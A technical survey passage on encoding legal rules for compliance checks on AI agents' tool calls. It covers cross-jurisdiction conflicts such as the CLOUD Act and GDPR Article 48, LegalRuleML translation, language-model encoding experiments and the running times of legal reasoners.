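Rotolo and Sartor give an example of the first two. An Italian company agrees to deliver goods to a British company under a contract governed by US law, and the British company sues for breach. The Italian court has jurisdiction under the Brussels Convention, but under the Rome Convention it has to apply US law because the parties chose it. The choice of law affects the outcome, since Italian law tends to limit the liability of a diligent debtor and US law is stricter. If both countries' rules were combined in a single rule set, the debtor would be both liable and not liable. The Italian judge can avoid this contradiction by applying only the US rules on liability.

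In *The modular logic of private international law*, Phan Minh Dung and Sartor (2011) turned this idea into a formal model. Each legal system is a separate module with its own rules, and a module can pass a question to another. In one example, the Italian module determines which court is competent and which law applies, then gets the answer on liability from the US module. The model doesn't need to rank Italian and US liability rules because it never compares them. Dung and Sartor suggest that it could also govern dealings between agents from virtual societies with different rules, without a central regulator.

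Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, in *Arg-tuProlog*, present a tool that implements such modules. Their example concerns Marius, a defendant who lives in Rome. In outline, the modules are:

```
brussels:  a court is competent if a member state's module returns it
italy:     the court in Rome is competent if the defendant lives in Rome
bulgaria:  the court in Sofia is competent if the defendant has a
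           place of business in Sofia
```

The tool returns only the Roman court if Marius's business is also in Rome, but returns both courts if it is in Sofia. Calegari and colleagues treat the second result as an inconsistency to show the user. However, two courts can be competent at the same time, and a claimant may be free to choose between them. A check should therefore report two answers here and reserve "conflict" for norms that nobody can obey together.

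Separating the systems doesn't remove every conflict. Rotolo and Sartor list several ways in which one can return:

- Under the doctrine of renvoi, a court may have to consider the other country's choice-of-law rules too, and these may point to yet another system. If they point back to the court's own law, a program without a stopping rule could pass the question back and forth for ever.
- Some of the court's own rules are mandatory and override whatever foreign law would otherwise apply.
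- A court can refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result violates its country's public policy.
- Many US states use interest analysis, which accepts that the laws of two states can genuinely conflict.

Rotolo and Sartor also consider a variation on their example in which the defaulting party is a public body and its official acted in good faith. The Italian Constitution might protect the official from liability that US law imposes, and an Italian judge can't ignore the Constitution. They therefore reintroduce a ranking, labelling each rule with its legal system and placing the US rules above the Italian ones unless Italian constitutional norms apply. In that case the reasoner can remain sceptical and draw no conclusion.

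All these methods assume a single judge deciding a private dispute. But a company may have to answer to public authorities in two countries at once, each applying its own law.

### A US order for emails stored in Ireland

Suppose an Irish cloud provider stores a French customer's emails in Dublin. A US court with jurisdiction over the provider orders it to hand over the emails, and the agent that handles legal requests proposes to send them.

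The U.S. *CLOUD Act* (2018) extended disclosure duties to data abroad. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2713, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or authority's order to transfer or disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced in Europe only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. This rule is "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", so it doesn't forbid every disclosure that a foreign authority has requested, even when the order itself has no legal force.

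Whether the provider may send the emails depends on a two-step test, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.) The provider needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and it also needs a ground for transfer under Chapter V. The foreign request by itself is neither. A simplified encoding looks like this:

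```
us1: order, control                ⇒O[US] disclose
eu1: personal_data                 ⇒O[EU] ¬disclose
eu2: legal_basis, transfer_ground  ⇒P[EU] disclose
eu3: order, direct_agreement       ⇒C[EU] legal_basis

eu2 > eu1
```

Here "disclose" means sending the data to the US authority. The fact `direct_agreement` is true if an agreement allows US authorities to make binding requests directly to European companies. Article 48 is one source of rule eu3, a constitutive rule that defines when a foreign order counts as a legal obligation. The ban, eu1, comes from the GDPR's general rule that transfers must meet the regulation's conditions.

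If there is no such agreement and no other legal basis, the reasoner derives O[US](disclose) and O[EU](¬disclose). Rotolo and Sartor label only the rules, but here the duties are labelled too, so neither cancels the other. This matches the provider's position. The US court can enforce its order under US law, but EU law doesn't recognise that order, and a European data protection authority can penalise the transfer under the GDPR.

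Small changes in the facts alter the result under EU law:

| Facts | Position under the GDPR | Response of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement covers the request, and there is no other legal basis | The provider may not send the data | Block and refer |
| An agreement provides for binding direct requests and contains appropriate safeguards | The provider may send the data | Allow once a lawyer has confirmed this |
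| The only agreement is a treaty for cooperation between authorities | The provider should generally refer the US authority to the competent national authority | Block and refer |
| The data concern an abducted child | The child's vital interests may supply a legal basis, but the transfer also needs a ground | Refer urgently |
| The US authority serves the order on a parent company in the United States, which asks the Irish provider for the data | Article 48 doesn't apply, but sending the data to the parent must still pass both steps | Block until someone has established both |

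In the last row, a rule that tests only for Article 48 would wrongly let the data go to the parent company, because the foreign authority never contacted the Irish provider.

### What a single ranking would lose

A programmer might remove the labels and rank the two laws. If us1 outranks eu1, the reasoner derives a duty to disclose and no ban. The gate then sends the emails, and its log records no breach of EU law. If eu1 outranks us1, the gate blocks the transfer, but the provider's list of duties no longer includes the US order, so the provider might not respond to the court. Without a ranking, the reasoner derives neither the duty nor the ban and treats both disclosing and withholding the emails as weakly permitted, although the provider could face penalties for either.

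A ranking also hides a remedy that depends on both duties. U.S. Congress allowed a provider to ask the court to modify or quash an order for a customer's communications. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". It has 14 days after service of the order, unless the government agrees to more time or the court allows it. As a rule:

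```
us2: O[US](disclose), O[EU](¬disclose),
     foreign_customer, qualifying_government  ⇒P[US] file_motion
```

If the US duty outranks the EU ban, the second condition fails. If the ban outranks the duty, the first condition fails. Under either ranking, the reasoner never finds that the provider may file the motion. With labelled duties, both conditions can hold. US law here refers to the content of foreign law, much as one module passes a question to another. (The rule simplifies the statute, because a lawyer has to judge what counts as a material risk.)

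Under the U.S. Code, a foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force with the United States and meets other conditions. Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that such agreements let foreign governments request data directly from US companies. Article 48 requires an agreement that supports US requests to companies in Europe. One treaty could do both, but an encoding needs a separate fact for each function. If it used a single fact called "agreement", the provider could file the motion only when the order already had a legal basis in the EU.

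This motion is available only if a qualifying government is involved. For orders outside the motion's scope, a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2704* leaves the common-law standards on comity unchanged. Comity is the consideration a court gives to another country's laws and interests, so the provider may still be able to raise the conflict.

When a provider does file the motion, the court has to weigh several factors, and a priority written in advance can't replace that weighing. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703*, a summary of the statute, mentions the interests of both countries, the possible penalties, the ties and location of the user and the provider, the importance of the information, and whether it could be obtained in a less harmful way. In the meantime, the provider must preserve the data but needn't produce it unless the court finds immediate production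 necessary.

The gate should therefore block the transfer, suspend any scheduled deletion of the emails and send the order to a lawyer, noting the 14-day limit. If nobody reviews the block in that time, the provider could lose its chance to file the motion.

Weights based on fines can identify the cheaper breach, but they can't make the transfer lawful, because the EDPB applies the same two-step test whether or not a refusal would lead to sanctions. For one specific situation, the EDPB has also taken the view that people's rights would override a company's interest in avoiding sanctions for refusing a foreign law enforcement request. Its guidelines are the regulators' reading of the GDPR, and a court could read the GDPR differently.

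### What a data-transfer verifier tests

*Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) presents a system that checks plans for moving personal data between jurisdictions. It breaks a plan into actions and gives each action to three language-model agents, which examine the law, the business context and the risks. A fourth agent combines their analyses and decides whether the action complies.

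They tested it on 200 constructed cases under Article 16 of Japan's data protection act, which limits the use of personal data to the stated purpose. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Type of case (50 each) | Single agent correct | Four agents correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly compliant | 16% | 90% |
| Clearly in violation | 100% | 100% |
| Compliant because of consent | 48% | 58% |
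| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All 200 | 51% | 72% |

The single agent's perfect score on violations means little, because it also rejected most of the clearly compliant actions. The four-agent system corrected much of this but took an average of 9.3 seconds per case instead of 1.4. On the ambiguous cases, both systems were right less than half the time. An encoded rule would help most in the consent cases. Once someone has established that the customer consented to the use, Article 16 permits it, and a rule engine would get this right every time. The model is several generations old, so current models might score quite differently.

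The test doesn't cover conflicts between legal systems, and Nguyen and colleagues leave cases that involve several jurisdictions to future work. They describe an action by the company's context, the purpose, the proposed operation and any additional context, with no separate field for the countries involved or the law that applies. The verdict is either "compliant" or "non-compliant", so the system couldn't report that US law requires the Irish provider to disclose the emails and EU law forbids it.

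## LegalRuleML and the translation of law into executable rules

An encoded rule needs a record of which country's law it belongs to, when it is in force and which clause it comes from. LegalRuleML is an XML format for storing rules with this information. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines it as an extension of RuleML, a general language for exchanging rules. Governatori co-chaired the committee that wrote the standard, whose rule types closely resemble those of DDL.

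### What a LegalRuleML file records

LegalRuleML has separate statements for constitutive and prescriptive rules. A constitutive statement defines a concept, and its conclusion can't be a duty or a permission. A prescriptive statement attaches an obligation, prohibition, permission or right to its conditions. A right is a permission for one party that implies duties for others. The markup can name both the bearer of a duty and the other party to it, which distinguishes a company's promise to a vendor from its promise to a magazine.

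Each rule can be strict, defeasible or a defeater, as in DDL, and an override states which of two rules prevails. Fallback duties go into an ordered "suborder list", which corresponds to DDL's ⊗ operator. Each duty in the list takes effect only after every duty before it has been violated. A permission is useful only at the end of the list, because nobody can violate a permission and so any item after it would never take effect.

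OASIS notes that a programmer can merge a duty and a separate rule about its violation into one such list. The merge is correct only if the law accepts the later act as a repair, as the data-retention policy showed.

Contracts often attach one penalty to many norms. In LegalRuleML, a programmer can write the penalty once, link it to each norm, and store dated versions of it. In one example from the standard, statutory damages rise from $500 in 2000 to $750 in 2006 and $1,000 in 2010. The reasoner uses the amount that applied at the time of the offence.

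A file also holds information about the rules themselves:

| Metadata | What it records | Use in a runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The provisions behind a rule, or behind part of a rule | Citing the clause in a refusal |
| Validity | When the rule comes into force, takes effect and applies | Leaving out rules that are not in force |
| Jurisdiction | The territory or subject matter that the rule covers | Selecting the rules for one legal system |
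| Authority | Who issued or endorsed the rule | Ranking a statute above a regulation |
| Role | Who wrote the encoding | Knowing whom to ask about an error |
| Alternatives | Mutually exclusive readings of the same text | Choosing one reading before the check runs |

The jurisdiction label only helps to sort rules and doesn't decide which country's law governs a dispute. The validity dates apply to the rule rather than the duty it imposes, so the licence's 24-hour limit for removing results has to be written into the rule's content. The file only points to an external definition of the difference between achievement and maintenance obligations.

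Alternatives are useful when lawyers disagree about a text. Suppose the licence doesn't define "publish", so it is unclear whether presenting results at a closed meeting counts. A programmer can encode both readings as alternatives and specify the context in which each applies, such as a particular court's jurisdiction, but someone still has to decide which reading is right.

### Article 2 in markup

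The licence's ban on publishing, with removal as the fallback duty, looks roughly like this:

```
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="art2a">
  <ruleml:Rule key=":r2a">
    <lrml:hasStrength><lrml:DefeasibleStrength/></lrml:hasStrength>
    <ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="voc:evaluate"/></ruleml:Atom>
    </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:SuborderList>
        <lrml:Prohibition>
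          <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="voc:publish"/></ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Prohibition>
        <lrml:Obligation>
          <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="voc:remove"/></ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Obligation>
      </lrml:SuborderList>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

<lrml:OverrideStatement>
  <lrml:Override over="#art2b" under="#art2a"/>
</lrml:OverrideStatement>

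<lrml:Association>
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#licence-article-2"/>
  <lrml:toTarget keyref="#art2a"/>
</lrml:Association>
```

The override ranks the permission for approved publication (2b) above the ban. This permission needs its own statement. The association links the ban to the text of Article 2. The prefix `voc` refers to a separate vocabulary file that defines "evaluate", "publish" and "remove".

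An agent can't be checked directly against this file, because LegalRuleML is a format for storing and exchanging rules. OASIS describes it as independent of any logical framework, and labels the chapter on overrides and fallback duties "non-normative", meaning it is guidance rather than a requirement. As Wiles points out, the standard doesn't define which obligations follow from a given set of facts. Two programs could therefore read the same valid file and return different verdicts, for example because one blocks ambiguity and the other propagates it. LegalRuleML meets most of the eight requirements for a legal rule language, but it lacks exact semantics. A reasoner has to supply them, and someone first has to translate the file into the reasoner's language.

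### A parser for defeasible deontic logic

Governatori, Palmirani and Asif presented a program that does this for DDL at the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal Representations (NLL2FR 2025). Its output runs on the ASP implementation of DDL.

The parser accepts only some of the formulas that LegalRuleML allows. A rule's conditions may be a list of statements joined by "and", and any item may be a group of statements joined by "or". The conclusion may be a single statement, several joined by "and", or a suborder list. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif say that these forms cover most legal norms, since deeper nesting of "and" and "or" is uncommon in legal texts.

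The translation of a rule depends on its form:

- For an "or" in the conditions, the parser invents a new term and writes one constitutive rule for each alternative that establishes it.
- For a conclusion that mixes obligations and permissions, it writes a separate rule for each.
- For variables, it adds a domain (such as the list of all persons), so that the ASP system can instantiate the rule.
- For a suborder list, it makes the first duty the conclusion of an ordinary rule and links each later duty to the one before it.

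The chain from a fine to community service to prison, for example, becomes:

```
prescriptiveRule(r, pay_fine).
compensate(r, pay_fine, do_community_service, 1).
compensate(r, do_community_service, do_imprisonment, 2).
```

The parser ignores the metadata, so a rule that the file marks as repealed in 2019 or limited to Queensland will apply everywhere and at all times once translated. A runtime check therefore needs another program to select the relevant rules before translation and to keep the links to the source text, so that the check can still cite the clause behind a refusal. The paper shows how to write overrides in LegalRuleML but not how the parser translates them, and all its sample rules are defeasible.

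### John's spent conviction

The test case is an Australian scheme under which a conviction for a less serious crime becomes "spent", or hidden from public view, after a waiting period. The period is five years if the court dealt with the offender as a minor and ten years otherwise. A conviction qualifies if the offender received no prison sentence or one of at most 30 months.

Governatori, Palmirani and Asif apply the rules to the case of John, who was born on 1 January 2000. A court convicted him of shoplifting on 10 October 2017 and did not imprison him. For a check on 18 November 2024, the program concludes that he was a minor when convicted, that the waiting period has ended, that the conviction is spent, and that he may choose not to disclose the charge or the conviction.

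The last conclusion doesn't follow from the printed rules. The only one on disclosure gives this permission to people who were pardoned or wrongfully convicted, and the facts include neither a pardon nor a wrongful conviction. The full program presumably has another rule for spent convictions.

The printed translation of the "or" about prison sentences contains a more instructive error. The parser should write one rule for people without a prison sentence and another for people with a short one. In the listing, both conditions carry the first rule's label, which leaves the second rule with no conditions. Read literally, the second rule always applies, so even a ten-year sentence would be spent once the waiting period was over. John's case can't reveal this error because he never went to prison, so he gets the right answer either way. The program that ran may not contain the error, since some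 names in its output differ from those in the listing. But the example shows why each alternative in a rule needs its own test case, including one that should fail.

### The earlier translation by Lam and Hashmi

Lam and Hashmi had already built a translator from LegalRuleML to SPINdle, the older theorem prover. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif note that the translator, like SPINdle, doesn't support variables. Lam and Hashmi's paper covers more in other respects. Their translator turns each override into a pair in the superiority relation and uses ⊗ to append penalties to the norm they belong to. In the paper's sample contract, a buyer who doesn't pay an invoice within seven days must pay it with 5% interest, and later with 6.5%.

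Their translator also has to choose a strength for any rule that lacks one. It makes constitutive rules strict and prescriptive rules defeasible. Making constitutive rules strict is risky because legal definitions often have exceptions, and no exception can defeat a strict rule. Encoders should therefore state the strength of every rule.

LegalRuleML lets one rule refer to the violation of another. Lam and Hashmi translate this incorrectly, counting a rule as violated if its conditions are not met. A violation should require that the rule applies and that the agent has disobeyed it. Under their translation of the evaluation licence, an agent that had never evaluated the product would count as having violated the ban on publishing results. A check could then wrongly apply any penalty that depended on that violation.

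They tested the translator on the 2016 version of the Australian telecommunications code, which in LegalRuleML consists of 6 constitutive statements, 78 prescriptive statements and 10 overrides. The translator can also convert a SPINdle theory back into LegalRuleML, but the conversion loses the metadata. A company should therefore keep the LegalRuleML file as its master copy and make corrections there.

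### How much law exists in this form

The telecommunications code has fewer than 100 encoded statements. According to Wiles, DAPRECO, the GDPR library of about 1,000 rules, is the largest freely available collection in LegalRuleML and input/output logic. It has no compensatory norms, so it can't be used to test whether translation preserves fallback duties in a large body of real law.

DAPRECO also shows the limits of a shared format, because its rules are in LegalRuleML but their formulas use a variant of input/output logic that treats every event and state as an individual. Wiles repeats an example from DAPRECO's developers, a rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. In the full formalism, this rule needs separate individuals for wearing a tie, not wearing one, being blond, the "or", and leaving the room. The formula states that these individuals exist, but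 the forms that the DDL parser accepts have no place for such statements. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif say that other systems cannot use DAPRECO because its encoding was made for one specific logic.

Encoding is also slow, which is the main reason to try language models for it. Horner and colleagues report, from anecdotal evidence on large projects, that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout.

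### Language models as encoders

Horner and colleagues asked language models to translate part of the telecommunications code's chapter on complaints into DDL. DeepSeek-R1 first divided the text into short passages. The test set had 22 of them, and the researchers used another 44 from other sections for fine-tuning. They compared eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The best prompt gave step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

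They scored each translation with six questions. The first asks whether the rules cover everything in the passage. The other five ask, for each rule, whether the syntax is valid, the meaning is correct, the deontic operator is right, the conditions are appropriate and the names are clear. Once a rule fails a question, it also fails all the later ones. The score for a passage is

S = m × (average share of the five questions that its rules pass)

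where m is 1 if the translation is complete and 0.5 if it isn't. Suppose a model writes two rules for a passage. One is perfect, and the other turns a permission into an obligation, so it passes only two questions out of five. The average is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, or 0.35 if a third rule is missing. A high score can therefore hide a serious legal error, and the researchers also counted how many passages were perfect.

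To compare the models with an older rule-based pipeline by Dragoni and colleagues, they matched the generated rules against 52 rules written by experts:

| Method | Rules generated | Same conclusion as an expert rule | Same conclusion and conditions | Share of generated rules that match fully | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
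| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages together | 36 | 30 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (second of three settings) | 45 | 41 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

The reported figures for the older pipeline in the last two columns are 59% and 67%, but they aren't directly comparable because its developers counted only 36 expert rules.

Even the best methods missed 16 of the 52 expert rules. Most of the generated rules had the right conclusion, and in these experiments they always matched the experts' choice of obligation, permission or prohibition. The conditions were wrong more often. GPT-4o, working passage by passage, wrote ten rules with a correct conclusion but the wrong conditions.

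The models would probably score lower on other laws. The researchers improved the prompt over several rounds, and some of the errors they corrected came from a passage in the test set. They also evaluated the fine-tuned models on the test set after each round of training and found that only the first round helped. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the models gave different answers to the same prompt. A company should therefore translate a law once, review the result and keep it, rather than have a model translate the law again for each check.

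### Errors in the translations

Some of the errors would change which actions a gate allows. One translation listed four situations in which a supplier may close a complaint but omitted the general ban on closing complaints. A gate that blocks only what is forbidden would then let an agent close any complaint. Other translations joined conditions with "and" where the code uses "or", or used conditions unrelated to the text.

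The models also had trouble with cross-references. The code lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created the condition "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but never connected it to their rules for that clause. No rule in the encoding can establish the condition, so the permission applies only if someone supplies compliance as a fact.

Horner and colleagues tried to make the models use names consistently. Giving them the full history of earlier translations made the results slightly worse. When given only a list of earlier names, the models reused them where they didn't belong. Having one model extract the names and another write the rules didn't help either, mostly because of extraction mistakes.

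The prompt includes no instruction to set priorities between rules, so a default-deny gate may block an act that the law expressly permits as an exception to a ban. The third worked example is also questionable. It translates a clause that forbids suppliers to disclose personal information without the consumer's consent, "except as required to manage a Complaint" with the industry ombudsman. The sample answer turns the ombudsman exception into a duty to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks. The words can support that reading, but they can also mean only that the ban doesn't apply, as with the sign that permits U-turns.

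Other tests also found errors that are hard to notice. Wiles had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into his version of input/output logic. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but contained the wrong norm. Two of these imposed duties on the wrong people, and in one case GPT-4's comments described the correct result.

Bianca Steffes and Diogo Sasdelli, in a paper in the NLL2FR proceedings, tested GPT-5 and two other models on negated conditionals and found the models unreliable, though better prompts helped. Even people can easily misread such sentences. For example, "it is not the case that if the vendor approves, the agent must publish" normally means that approval doesn't create a duty to publish. If a model translates the sentence as a negated material conditional, the formula states that the vendor has approved, which the original doesn't say, and that the agent has no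 duty to publish.

Most of these models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may make fewer errors of this kind.

### What experts still have to decide

A better model can't settle what a law means when experts disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in DDL. When they worked independently, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and it does so only for provisions that come up in a case.

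The experts' rules for the telecommunications code were also incomplete. The code requires suppliers to explain how they prioritise complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The experts encoded only the first case. Some models encoded both and lost marks for the extra rules, which the text arguably supports. So models can help find omissions in human work, and a reviewer should check any extra rule against the text before deleting it.

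The copyright experiment suggests starting with the vocabulary. If a lawyer and a programmer first agree on terms and write down their meanings, a model can draft rules with those terms, and reviewers can compare the drafts with the legal text. Reviewers should check every condition, since most of the partly correct rules had errors in their conditions. They also have to add the priorities, connect the cross-references and decide which fallback duties count as repairs.

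A second review should follow the translation into the reasoner's language, because the translation can introduce errors even if the LegalRuleML file is correct. Lawyers can contribute without reading ASP code by writing short cases with the verdicts they expect, such as a man with a ten-year sentence whose conviction must never become spent. A programmer can then rerun these cases whenever the law, the encoding or the translator changes.

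## Computing cost and the behaviour of governed agents

A reviewed encoding still has to run before every tool call, and a gate that took a minute per call would make most agents useless. The time each check takes depends on the logic, the number of rules and facts, and whether the gate tests one action or a whole plan. Even a fast check can fail to keep an agent within the law. In one experiment with a simulated robot arm, the reasoner took a few milliseconds but often worked from wrong facts.

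### How the time grows

Complexity theory describes how the worst-case time to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For a legal check, the size is the number and length of the rules and facts.

| Task | Worst case | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Derive all conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory, or of a DDL theory with permissions | Linear time | Twice as many rules take about twice as long |
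| Decide whether a conclusion holds in every answer set of a propositional ASP program | co-NP-hard | One counterexample settles the question, but every known method may have to search through exponentially many candidates |
| Decide whether a conclusion holds in every extension of a propositional default theory | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | The same search, and checking a single candidate may need another search of its own |

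Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001) proves that when the rules contain no variables, the conclusions of a defeasible theory can be computed in time proportional to its length. The method first rewrites the theory to remove priorities and defeaters, which lengthens it by no more than a constant factor. When the program then proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of every rule. When it refutes a statement, it deletes every rule that has the statement as a condition. A rule with no conditions left establishes its conclusion if no rule for the opposite remains. The computation takes linear time because the program deletes each condition and each rule at most once.

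In the evaluation licence, for example, the program removes the only condition of the ban on publishing because "evaluate" is a fact. If there is neither an approval nor a commission, the program deletes the rules that require either, and the ban stands.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues proved in 2013 that conclusions in their logic of strong and weak permissions can also be computed in linear time, so adding duties, permissions and repair chains keeps the computation linear.

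Georg Gottlob established the result for Reiter's default logic in 1992. To show that a conclusion does not hold in every extension, a reasoner has to find one extension without it. Confirming that a candidate is an extension requires consistency tests in full classical logic, each of which can be a long search. Simpler rules help only partly. Maher points out that sceptical reasoning remains co-NP-hard even if every fact is a single literal and every default has a very restricted if-then form.

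DDL avoids these searches because it refutes both sides of an unranked conflict instead of exploring each one. This is also why it does not derive the duty to write a log entry in the earlier example. Deriving that duty requires reasoning by cases, and the number of cases can double with each unranked conflict.

None of this predicts how long a particular set of rules takes to evaluate. For example, the licence has only one answer set in ASP, so a solver has no alternatives to search.

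### How instantiation multiplies rules

Legal rules have variables because they apply to every licensee or every dataset. Before a propositional reasoner can use such a rule, a program has to copy it for each individual. In one of Maher's examples, four of five rules about birds contain a variable, so with two birds, Ethel and Tweety, the five rules become nine. A single priority between two of the rules becomes four, and two of these are useless because they compare a rule about Ethel with a rule about Tweety.

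With n individuals, a rule with k variables has n^k copies. A rule about a licensee, a product and a set of results has three variables, so 100 individuals give a million copies and 1,000 give a billion. The reasoner's time is linear in the number of copies, so it also grows as n^k. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) finds the same contrast in a defeasible logic designed for large data sets, where inference is linear for propositional theories and exponential for arbitrary ones.

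The exponent depends on the rules, so for a fixed statute whose rules have at most three variables, the number of copies grows with the cube of the number of individuals. Assigning types to the variables reduces the number of copies further. With 20 licensees, 5 products and 100 sets of results, the rule needs only 10,000 copies. Modern ASP systems also leave out many copies whose conditions the facts can never satisfy.

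A runtime check often needs only one copy of each rule, because the proposed call already specifies the agent, the action and the resource, and the gate can fill in those values first. This works less well when a rule refers to the past. To apply a ban on emailing outsiders after reading customer data, for example, the gate has to consider every earlier read in the agent's log.

### One action or a whole plan

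To test a single call, the reasoner adds the proposed call to the current facts and derives the consequences once. Checking before deployment that an agent's entire procedure complies with the law is a much larger task. A procedure with 20 yes-or-no decisions can have 2^20 paths, or more than a million. If ten of its steps can happen in any order, those steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

Silvano Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Pierre Kelsen proved that checking business processes against obligations is computationally hard, even for processes built from simple blocks. Checking each block separately is not enough, because a duty that arises in one block may still be in force in the next and be fulfilled or breached there. Verifying a breach on a given path is quick, but it is hard to establish that no path contains one.

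Between these extremes, a gate can test one planned sequence. It tests the first action, updates the facts as if that action had been taken, tests the second action, and so on. A plan of eight steps needs eight derivations. This suits an agent that writes a plan before it starts, although the gate must test again if a tool returns something unexpected.

Looking ahead can find problems that a call-by-call check would find too late. Suppose the vendor has refused to approve publication, and a magazine offers the agent a commission to publish its results by Friday. A call-by-call check would let the agent accept, because nothing forbids accepting. But the agent would then have to break either the licence or the new contract. A check that also considered the duty to publish by Friday would find this conflict before the agent accepted.

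### Seven reasoners on the same licence

In 2023, Robaldo and colleagues timed seven reasoners on the evaluation licence. They generated cases with different licensees, products and results, and chose at random which acts had taken place. They used a computer with a 1.8 GHz Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. The table shows the time in seconds to process all the cases together.

| Reasoner | 10 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases |
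|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo (ASP) | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| DLV2 (ASP) | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| DLV (ASP with inheritance between rules) | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.097 |
| SHACL (rules for RDF data) | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| SPINdle (defeasible logic) | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
| PROLEG (legal rules in Prolog) | 0.398 | 0.631 | 1.374 |
| Arg2P (argumentation) | 398 | 1,040 | 1,927 |

The small differences among the first five mean little. DLV2 took longer for 10 cases than for 30, so start-up time and chance probably account for much of its result.

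Arg2P took between 35 and 40 seconds per case at every size, which is too slow for most gates even if they check one case at a time. Robaldo and colleagues had not expected it to be so slow. They attribute the delay to the graph of arguments that Arg2P builds, and note that only Arg2P and PROLEG explained their conclusions. They describe the loss of speed as a trade-off for explainability. That seems too pessimistic for a legal gate, which mainly needs to record the rule and the facts behind each verdict. AgenticRei, the prototype that checks tool calls, records the matched rule without any such delay.

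Another test used up to 200 copies of the licence's rules, each with its own vocabulary and ten cases. SPINdle and PROLEG each took more than 15 seconds on the largest set, which had 1,600 norms. Because SPINdle has no variables, it had to process 2,000 instantiated copies of the licence, 40 times as many as in the test with 50 cases. If its running time had grown linearly from that test, it would have taken about 7.5 seconds, so the program seems to slow down more than the logic requires. SPINdle's figures also omit the time a separate program took to instantiate the rules.

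Clingo was the fastest when the number of rules grew, and DLV2 was the fastest when the number of cases grew. Robaldo and colleagues explain that more cases mostly add to the work of instantiation, which DLV2 handles better, while more rules mostly add to the work of searching for answers, which Clingo handles better. They recommend DLV2 for checking large amounts of data, such as a bank's transactions, against a few rules. An agent's gate usually checks one call against many rules, so Clingo looks like the better choice there.

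All these figures come from software that is now several years old, so they are best treated as a baseline. The 200 copies of the rules in the test also never interact, whereas in a real statute a definition in one chapter may supply the condition for an exception in another.

### Two newer measurements

Robaldo's *Deontic Logic Reified* uses real law instead of copied rules. It translates Chapter II of the GDPR, on the principles of data processing, from the DAPRECO library into rules for an RDF reasoner. Of the 65 rules, 26 attach duties, permissions or prohibitions to conditions, 24 define terms such as lawful processing, and 15 are exceptions. The rules also represent time, so the reasoner can check whether processing stayed lawful throughout an interval.

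On randomly generated sets of facts, Robaldo's new reasoner averaged 1.9 to 2.0 seconds per set, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 seconds for his earlier SHACL reasoner. He attributes the improvement to superiority relations, which replace the older system's "unless proven otherwise" conditions. But he also dropped the SHACL software and switched to a leaner way of storing the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. He also didn't run Clingo or DLV2 on the same rules, so the test doesn't show whether two seconds is a good time for those rules.

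A two-second delay before each call may be tolerable for an agent whose model already takes several seconds to choose an action. But these rules cover only one of the GDPR's eleven chapters, and the experiment didn't measure how the delay grows as rules are added.

Robaldo also had to test whether the rules worked together, which took further work. He arranged sample facts in a tree. At the root is a duty, such as keeping processing lawful. The next level adds a way to fulfil it (the person consented), then an exception (the person is 14, and the usual minimum age for consent is 16), then an exception to that (the country has lowered the age to 14). For one group of seven rules, the tree gave seven combinations to test, out of 64 that include the root. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional rule.

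The shortcut works because, in Robaldo's encoding, no definition depends on another and the different grounds for lawful processing don't affect each other. A statute with long chains of definitions would need more tests. The procedure tests only whether the code behaves as its author intended. Robaldo assumes that the DAPRECO library interprets the GDPR correctly, although Hublet and colleagues found many faults in the library. Translating the chapter took him about a month, which suggests that human labour will limit such systems well before computing time does.

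Joshi and colleagues report much shorter times for AgenticRei. A complete check, including any duties attached to a permission, took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine. The query itself took less than one millisecond, and the rest was spent sending it to the engine over HTTP.

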